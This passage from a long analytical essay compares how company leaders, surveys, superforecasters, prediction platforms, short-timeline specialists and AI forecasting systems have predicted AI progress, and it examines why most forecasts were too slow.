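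Company leaders don't always gain from making AI sound more advanced, however. Anthropic crosses a threshold in its safety policy if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

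In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic therefore understated the acceleration in a document where a higher number would have had awkward consequences. A reader who discounted all company estimates equally for hype would have adjusted this one in the wrong direction.

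Selection is a subtler problem because it affects even leaders who sincerely believe what they say. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders had been among the first to see that AI improves across the board with more computing power and data. "I can't overemphasize how unlikely it seemed at the time," he said. Someone who thought the idea was wrong is unlikely to have started a company that depended on it. Agreement among today's leaders is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who came to the question without a view.

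Amodei was right about scaling, which should count in his favour, but he told Patel that in 2019 he had put the odds of it working at 50/50. If scaling had failed, he would probably not be running one of the world's most valuable companies, and few people would be asking for his forecasts. The leaders' record before 2025 is therefore good partly because people who bet wrongly were less likely to become leaders. Predictions the leaders made after becoming prominent, such as those in the table, are a fairer test.

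### The founders of AI

The first leaders of the field were badly wrong about how fast it would progress. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, guessed in 1962 that machines would trigger an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978. By 1970, eight years after that guess, he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, sixteen years later than his first date. In 1967 Marvin Minsky was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

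Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, checked the original sources and found that some of the most famous examples are exaggerated. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able within twenty years to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and in some kinds of problem solving. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the article was unreliable; it gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

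Not everyone shared the founders' optimism. Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973 and says that only some of the earliest researchers expected human-level AI within a couple of decades. The first known survey, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said longer. Interpolating within the middle group puts the median at around 2014. As in 2026, the best-known people in the field expected human-level AI to arrive decades earlier than the typical researcher did.

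That precedent favours the typical researcher, but today's leaders have better evidence than Simon had. AI's founders were guessing at the difficulty of problems they had barely begun to study, and some thought a machine that played great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Amodei and his colleagues extrapolate trends they have measured for years, and their short-range predictions have been off by months. Their forecasts of AGI are more like Simon's, because they assume that success on the tasks machines have mastered will carry over to the rest. Amodei told Patel that his one fundamental doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

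### Filings and interviews

An executive who exaggerates in an interview risks little beyond embarrassment. But US securities law makes a company liable to investors for material misstatements in the filing it uses to sell shares, so its lawyers have good reason to check every number. Similarly, Greenblatt trusts the specific claims in the technical reports that Anthropic publishes with its models, but doesn't much trust Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks.

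The history of the 90% claim supports him. Amodei called it "absolutely true" in an interview when the share of merged code was about half. Anthropic's June 2026 publication gave a lower figure than its leaders had quoted and explained the difference. The October filing gave a figure for a particular month. The formal documents have been more reliable about the recent past than the leaders' statements.

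A formal report can still rest on weak reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a staff survey with a small sample and questions too coarse to show much about overall risk.

Filings are less useful for forecasts. Investors can sue over a risk that a company fails to mention, so its lawyers prefer wording that covers almost any outcome. Early in November 2026, for example, Anthropic's filing said that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Amodei gave a more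 specific forecast in an interview, where he said he was 70 to 80% confident of Nobel-level models within two to four years. That forecast can be scored in March 2029.

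## Short-timeline specialists, open platforms and AI forecasting systems

A loose community of researchers and forecasters, mostly outside the AI companies, expects AGI almost as soon as the companies' leaders do. Its members tend to publish numerical forecasts with dates, which are easier to score than what executives say in interviews. The best-documented test of their forecasts so far is a survey about 2025.

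### The AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, invited people to forecast the state of AI a year later. It recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and 421 people responded. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, describes the group as young and worried. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Half expected HLMI by 2030, while the conference researchers surveyed in 2023 gave it even odds by 2047.

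| Question, for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks, with human experts at 1 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
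| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasts are good, especially compared with the expert panel's, but the FrontierMath result makes the respondents look more accurate than they were. About a third of them answered before OpenAI announced o3, a model that suddenly raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it, so the combined figure of 40% was nearly perfect partly because these errors cancelled out.

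On Cybench, some respondents thought the test was hard and didn't extrapolate its trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in three areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings.

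Revenue forecasts were the least accurate, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the combined total was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the answer 70% to 87% of the time on the five benchmarks, which is about right, but only 58% of the time on revenue.

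The survey found no evidence that people who expect HLMI soon understand AI better than people who don't. Respondents with dates of 2030 or earlier averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those with later dates averaged 0.059, on a leaderboard running from about −6 to 2. The later group scored slightly higher, but the gap was well within chance (p = 0.39).

There seem to be two reasons for this. First, the short-timeline respondents tended to forecast higher scores, but the outcomes fell on both sides of the group's median. Expecting more progress made forecasts more accurate on Cybench but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, and where the result was close to the median, forecasts slightly above and slightly below it did equally well. Second, someone can expect HLMI to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario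 *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree largely about how much benchmark scores show about progress towards HLMI, which a year of scores can't settle.

Respondents with later dates for HLMI did just as well on benchmarks as the others, so accuracy on benchmarks doesn't favor the earlier dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo work at the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the respondents had a median of 2030 for HLMI and were about right on benchmarks, which "would naively indicate" that HLMI is on track for 2030.

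The group's own staff placed well. Of 413 ranked forecasters, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than occurred. (Lifland chose the scoring method and ruled on the outcomes, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard.)

### How fast events have moved against *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company that automates its programming and then its research, and reaches superintelligence within 2027. The story includes many numbers so that readers could check it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They raised this to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August, depending on which measures are included and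 how they are averaged.

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| A leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| China merges its companies' AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |

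The revenue figure for September 2026 comes from Todd, who counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence during the 12 months of 2027. At a constant 90% of the scenario's pace, counted from its publication in April 2025, this advance would run from about March 2027 to spring 2028. At 70%, it would run from about October 2027 to spring 2029. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and company staff to slow, which pushed the advance back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

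The average pace also depends heavily on which measures are included. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. On "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up the work of improving AI, progress had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue, which depends on AI being useful, had since exceeded the prediction. Revenue is fair evidence of general usefulness, but the scenario's conclusion depends on uplift.

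Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger version of the complaint. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in the companies' own work. The task lengths in *AI 2027* are 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. Because task length grows exponentially, these ratios are less damaging to the scenario than they sound. In April 2026 Kokotajlo thought task lengths on METR's tests were doubling every four months. At that rate, a factor of 111 is nearly seven doublings, or about 27 months. The scenario's curve gets steeper over time, so it was at OpenAI's level less than 27 months earlier. Naam's data still suggest a much longer delay than a pace of 70–90% would, and he finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026.

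The scenario did worse on politics than on technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, the 2021 story that made Kokotajlo's reputation. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of his political and cultural predictions failed. Political errors matter for timelines because a government that slows AI development would delay AGI whatever the technical trend.

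### A most likely year is not a median

The title of *AI 2027* led many readers to think that its authors expected AGI in that year. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because AGI could arrive only a little earlier than expected but could arrive much later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 50% after that. Her most likely year is 2027, her median is the end of 2029, and she gives a 75% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

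Writing the story one period at a time, by asking what would probably happen next, may have made its timeline even shorter. If each of ten steps will most likely take one month but could take six, a story that gives every step its most likely length will finish in ten months. The most likely total is longer, because some of the steps will probably run late.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians have moved in both directions. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AI safety podcast interview, that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028. Both men then moved to later dates during 2025, which sceptics took as a retreat. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. (They define this as AI so useful that a leading company would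 rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.) In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved these medians earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because the length of tasks AI could complete on METR's tests had grown faster than they expected.

The biggest change came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. METR had estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale). That put events five months ahead of *AI 2027* on a measure closely related to the one that had looked worst in February.

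All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, at which point a company would prefer an all-AI research staff to the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

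This revision means that even the short-timeline specialists had forecast too slow a pace. In August, the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%, a forecast that would receive a logarithmic penalty of at least 3.2 if the acceleration happened. METR's estimate is uncertain, though, and its staff would not be surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

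The update also supports the 2027 date with several simpler projections, which give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them start from data about the same company. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes other well-known commentators who changed their forecasts at the same time. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take control from humans within six to twelve months. All of them were reacting to METR's report, so their new dates are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

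Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, broadly accepts METR's findings but thinks people infer too much from them. METR measured the automation of AI research, but people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that beats experts at everything, because it may require data that are slow to collect in other fields. METR's report contains no evidence about that step. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the speed-up. The first objection seems stronger to me. It barely affects the forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027, but it is a reason to forecast the date of AGI separately.

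### Samotsvety and the choice of forecasters

People who think superforecasters are too conservative about AI often cite Samotsvety, a small team with winning records in forecasting competitions. In January 2023, it gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. It defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts. A few months earlier, the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament had given a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. The definitions differ, and ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, but neither seems enough to explain a 28-fold gap.

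Both groups had earned their reputations by forecasting accurately, mostly on other subjects. The tournament recruited superforecasters to answer questions about many threats, whereas Samotsvety's members had chosen to spend time on AI, and several belonged to communities where people already took short timelines seriously. Lifland was a leading member of Samotsvety, so the team and *AI 2027* are not independent sources either.

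Samotsvety's forecasters may have learned things about AI that the other superforecasters hadn't, in which case their forecast deserves more weight. Or they may have become interested in AI because they already expected AGI soon, in which case their agreement shows little. Either way, the best forecasters disagree, so someone can get a higher number by consulting Samotsvety or a lower one by consulting the tournament.

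### Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one asks for a "weakly general" system that can pass a fairly undemanding Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam and learn the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one resolves when developers announce a single system that can do all of the following:

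- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and sound
- assemble a detailed model car from its instructions, using a robot body
- average at least 90% on the MMLU exam, with no subject below 75%
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

No item on the harder list requires a system to do a job, so a system could meet every requirement and still be unable to replace an accountant. A system that could replace every accountant would fail if it couldn't build the model car. That is probably the requirement current systems are furthest from meeting, so the date on this question is partly a forecast about robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work, so a system could meet it without being able to build the car, but not without being able to replace an accountant.

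In 2020 the median on the harder question was about 50 years away. By December 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, forecasters gave a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. Forecasters deserve credit for responding to evidence, but a shift of four decades in four years means that users in 2020 were either badly wrong or answering with very little information. Some of the shift may also come from new forecasters joining the question.

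Questions with shorter time horizons allow a better test. In 2019 Open Philanthropy funded a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with prizes. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear outcomes. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share prices.

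One reading, of which Prieto is rightly wary, is that AI improves faster than forecasters expect while its effects on the world arrive more slowly. Some questions about computing power concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than AI. Counts of papers over six months may depend mainly on the timing of conference deadlines. Most of the questions came due before ChatGPT or shortly after it. The AI Digest respondents only partly fit the pattern, because they overestimated public concern but greatly underestimated revenue.

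The tournament's forecasts were inaccurate despite the prizes. On Metaculus's version of the logarithmic score, higher is better, and a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. The crowd averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all such questions on the site, and forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters. In an earlier series with fewer questions, a hand-picked group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77. The questions were different, so this doesn't prove that the group was better, but it does suggest that Metaculus's general record is a poor guide to its accuracy on AI.

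### AI systems as forecasters

The people in all these groups have opinions about AI and, often, careers that depend on it. By 2026 it was also possible to ask an AI for a forecast. A forecasting system is usually an ordinary model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that takes it through a long research process. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked one such system, made by the company FutureSearch, whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and put the probability at 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%.

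The best AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on general questions, mostly about politics, economics and sport. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, which is a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. AI systems finished first and second in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. Metaculus users had given only a 15% chance that a bot would win.

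The Forecasting Research Institute runs another comparison, ForecastBench. In July 2026 it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It also warned that the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment, because the superforecasters had last answered in 2024.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked alone, without the teams that normally make them more accurate, and that some systems may just copy market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an obvious interest in the answer, but the point about copying is serious. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and systems can see the current price when they forecast them. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 entrants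 and found that none had reliably beaten the price they were given, and neither had the superforecasters. A system can therefore look as good as a superforecaster on these questions without adding any information beyond the market price.

Their record on AI is worse. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls the field "a forecasting anomaly", where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. In early summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI published its solution in September. The historical base rate implies about 2% for half a year, so the forecasters had adjusted for AI, but far too little. One such miss doesn't show poor calibration, since one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. Alexander's larger complaint is that the misses occur every year and in the same direction.

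AI forecasting systems are unlikely to be neutral judges between the insiders' dates and the experts', even though they have no salary at stake and no reputation tied to a forecast of 2027 or 2050. They gave much the same wrong answer as the human forecasters, probably for much the same reasons. They learn from human writing, and a system that researches AGI timelines will find the surveys, scenarios and platform medians described here. Its answer would then be a blend of existing forecasts, weighted in a way that nobody chose or can easily inspect.

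Most AGI questions are also conditional, unlike the questions on which AI systems have forecast well. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts in about 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The specialists Alexander consulted thought that AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters. Forecasts that put AGI in the 2040s also can't be checked for years.

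I would not give an AI forecasting system's date for AGI more weight than a survey median. These systems could be more useful on questions about AI progress that resolve within the next few months, because they can answer hundreds of them for a few dollars each. That would soon produce a large sample of resolved forecasts about AI alone, which no human group has.

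## Why the groups differ and why most were too slow

In October 2026, Todd ranked the main groups by how badly they had misjudged the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. The table adds earlier results and some groups he didn't rank.

| Group | How it was selected | Main weakness | Error on AI capabilities |
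|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Survey volunteers, weighted to match the population | Little knowledge of AI | Much too slow |
| Superforecasters | Accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about world events | Selection didn't test knowledge of AI | Much too slow in 2022, about as slow as experts since 2025 |
| Published AI researchers | Recent papers at leading venues | No test of forecasting skill | About right on near-term tasks in 2016, decades too slow on mathematics |
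| Expert panel | Prominence or a recommendation | Little time per question | Too slow, especially on mathematics and coding tests |
| Metaculus users | They chose to join | Unusual interest in AI, often without expertise | Too slow on benchmarks |
| Short-timeline specialists | Interest in AI, often with an early belief in short timelines | Shared sources and colleagues | Slightly too fast in *AI 2027*, too slow about the acceleration of 2026 |
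| Company leaders | They had already bet their careers on AI | Money and selection | Too fast, often by up to a year |

The separate studies support the two ends of Todd's ranking. The public expected slower progress than the experts on most of the panel's questions, and the leaders' predictions have mostly come true late or not at all. The order in the middle is less stable. Superforecasters expected clearly slower progress than AI specialists in the 2022 tournament. On the expert panel in 2025, their forecasts were usually indistinguishable from the experts' forecasts, and by spring 2026 they expected faster progress on software tasks than the experts did.

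Superforecasters have not always expected slower AI progress than specialists, as an older contest also shows. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, had superforecasters on the platform Hypermind predict AI's scores a year ahead on MATH and MMLU. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, they expected about 13% on MATH and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50%. Steinhardt's own forecast was even lower than theirs, and he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. All of these groups have at some point expected much slower progress than actually occurred.

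### Specialists and generalists in other fields

Superforecasters did worse than AI specialists in 2022. This is less surprising than it may seem, because the evidence that they beat experts in other fields is weaker than their reputation suggests.

Part of the reputation comes from Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which predates superforecasters. He found that political specialists forecasting their own subjects struggled to beat either people from other fields or a simple extrapolation of how often leaders fall or policies change. Reviewers often exaggerated this into a finding that experts do no better than chance.

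Tetlock had also asked some participants in 1988 and 1997 for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, which he could not fully score until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Specialists were better at forecasting which countries would become declared nuclear powers, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for everyone else. They did about as well as the others at forecasting which borders would change, scoring 0.097 against 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There were only four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, but the results suggest that expertise helps on some subjects and not on others.

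One of the paper's hypotheses is that experts do better where they can find out whether their judgements were accurate. If so, AI specialists should have an advantage in forecasting benchmark scores, because new results come out every few months. They have had no such feedback on their forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

The other part of the reputation comes from the US intelligence tournament and a widely repeated claim that superforecasters beat professional analysts by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, 2022) traced the claim to a study that compared a prediction market for intelligence analysts with the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts, which drew on ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. Good Judgment agrees that no data compare superforecasters directly with the analysts, though it points out that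 the project's method was 34.7% more accurate over 139 questions.

Much of that lead came from how the project combined its forecasts. It gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. In a follow-up, *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (IFP, 2023), Leech and Yagudin estimate that the lead in a fair comparison was about 10%, which was not statistically significant. They also describe a project with 217 infectious disease questions, where experienced forecasters beat the average expert by 3%. Experts who were also experienced forecasters did best.

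An advantage that small on politics or disease could easily disappear in a technical field. In 2022 Leech and Yagudin guessed, with only 40% confidence, that expertise might matter more in complex fields such as machine learning. The results of the tournament that began a few months later fit their guess, but the evidence is limited to a few AI questions. A lack of expertise also can't explain why the experts' forecasts were too slow as well.

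### Expecting little change

The Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers to take what Kahneman calls the outside view, by considering several reference classes before looking at the details of a case (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). Most of the project's tournament questions concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Governments rarely fall and wars rarely start in a span of a few months, so a forecaster who starts close to "no change" will usually do well, as the no-change rule did when the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 2022 tournament.

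The same habit can lead forecasters badly wrong when something unusual is happening. US intelligence warned from December 2021 that Russia might invade Ukraine, but Metaculus users didn't put the chance above 50% until mid-February 2022. On 18 February, days before the battle for Kyiv, forecasters gave a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city. Superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of an olympiad gold medal by mid-2025 may have made the same mistake, since no AI had ever come close to winning one.

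Still, superforecasters are not simply reluctant to change their minds. Mellers and colleagues found that how often people updated their forecasts was the best behavioural predictor of accuracy. On the expert panel, superforecasters also revised their view of AI's impact more than the experts did.

The superforecasters were also less cautious about a part of AI they knew well. Of several groups that forecast when AI would match top human forecasters on ForecastBench, they gave the earliest median, 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. They had noticed that the human scores dated from 2024 and that developers could enter one system after another, which made an early AI win more likely. AI had probably matched the top human forecasters by July 2026, so even the superforecasters were about two years late. But if a general preference for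 the status quo were the main cause of their errors, they should have been among the slowest on this question too, so knowledge of the subject seems to have mattered more.

People also overestimate some kinds of change. In Tetlock's long-range data, forecasts of nuclear proliferation were too high, although forecasts of border changes were too low on average.

### Misreading the curve

AI's score on a benchmark tends to follow an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly from near zero, then steeply, and flattens out as it nears 100%. Someone who extends the slow early stretch in a straight line will expect far too little progress.

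Forecasters can avoid this by converting scores to log-odds, which for a score *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A typical S-curve becomes a straight line on this scale. Going from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71 and going from 10% to 20% is a step of 0.81, so the two are similar amounts of progress, while going from 10% to 12% is a step of only 0.20. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated this when he made his early forecasts. Another year or two at the same pace could take a model that has just doubled its score from 2% to 4% most of the way up the curve, even though the gain so far looks small in percentage points.

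Steinhardt's contest gives a rough test of how much this mistake matters. The best score on MATH was about 7% when the benchmark came out, and its creators had written that accuracy was rising very slowly as models got larger. Forecasters expected 13% and the result was 50%. The rise was about seven times what they expected in percentage points, but just under four times in log-odds. On MMLU the score started at 44%, forecasters expected 57% and the result was 68%. These scores are in the steep middle of the curve, where a straight line is a good approximation, yet the rise was still almost twice what they expected on either scale. Misreading the curve could therefore explain part of the error on MATH but hardly any on MMLU.

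It doesn't explain the expert panel's forecast for FrontierMath either. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 19% when the panel made its forecasts in mid-2025. A straight line through those two points passes 75% by about early 2028, but the median expert didn't expect 75% until the end of 2030, so most of the panel expected slower progress than the straight line. A straight line in log-odds through the same points reaches 94% in late 2026, close to what happened. But two points are weak evidence of a trend, and anyone who compared the 19% with the score of about 24% that OpenAI had announced for its o3 model in December 2024 might have thought that progress had stalled.

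### Doubt about the faster trend

AI capabilities began to improve faster in 2024. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would stay at the faster pace or return to the earlier one, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the two. The faster pace continued, and he had also given too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up again.

Forecasting a pace halfway between the two trends was reasonable at the time, because unusually fast growth often slows down and the faster trend was about a year old. But if the two paces are equally likely, a forecaster who predicts the midpoint will be too slow on almost every benchmark when the faster trend continues, and too fast on almost all of them when it doesn't. Ten misses in the same direction could therefore come from a single uncertain judgement about the trend, and would not show that the forecaster was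 generally biased.

Metaculus users went further than Todd and moved their median date for AGI from 2031 to 2033 between early 2025 and February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Their question requires a robot to build a model car, so disappointment with robotics may explain some of the change.

Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since. The panel's experts seem to have kept their doubts for longer, because the forecasts they made in spring 2026 for software tasks still implied a sharp slowdown after that year. This explanation fits the errors of 2025 and 2026 better than the others do, but it can't account for the results of Steinhardt's contest, which took place three years before the faster trend began.

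### Little time per question

Todd calls his panel forecasts "rushed", and other panelists probably rushed theirs too. The median superforecaster on the panel spent about 15 to 18 minutes on each question, and the median expert around half as long. Good Judgment complained that superforecasters in ForecastBench were working largely alone, and that may also be true of this panel.

More time doesn't seem to have helped. Superforecasters spent twice as long as the experts and, if anything, predicted slower AI progress in 2025. Participants in the 2022 tournament spent dozens of hours forecasting, many of them in team debates, and made some of the worst AI forecasts on record.

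Discussion even seems to have worsened one of the tournament's forecasts, the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030. A reader of the Planned Obsolescence post who checked the tournament's report found that the experts had started with much higher figures than the superforecasters and lowered them after debate. The two groups ended up at roughly $100 million to $180 million, at most about three times what GPT-4 reportedly cost. Another reader suspected that superforecasters deferred to one another because they knew how good their colleagues' records were.

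Hurry explains careless answers, such as inconsistent forecasts on two related questions, better than it explains why most forecasts were too slow. Carelessness should produce errors in both directions, but most of the errors about AI capabilities were in the same direction.

### Capabilities and effects

Forecasters who underestimated how fast AI capabilities would advance did not always underestimate AI's effects on the world. Most were right to expect little effect on output and jobs so far, and the AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern about technology. In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, AI caused a surge of propaganda and shifted people's political views, but Nardo quotes him as saying he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion.

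AI companies' revenue is an exception, because it grew much faster than most forecasters expected. A company can start paying for AI within weeks, but changing a whole economy's growth rate requires many organisations to rearrange their work, and the tasks that AI can't yet do may hold up the rest.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, March 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public, and asked about AI's capabilities and its effects separately. The median person in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, slightly above the roughly 2% in standard medium-term projections. Economists still gave, on average, a 61% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid. Even in the moderate scenario, AI completes almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced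 person five days.

The researchers then asked everyone to suppose that AI progresses rapidly and surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists' growth forecast rose only to 3.5%. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, but all the experts together attributed only about half of that fall to AI. The researchers found that the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came more from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do than from different beliefs about how soon it would arrive. So an economist who learned that AI was years ahead of schedule might change their economic forecast only modestly.

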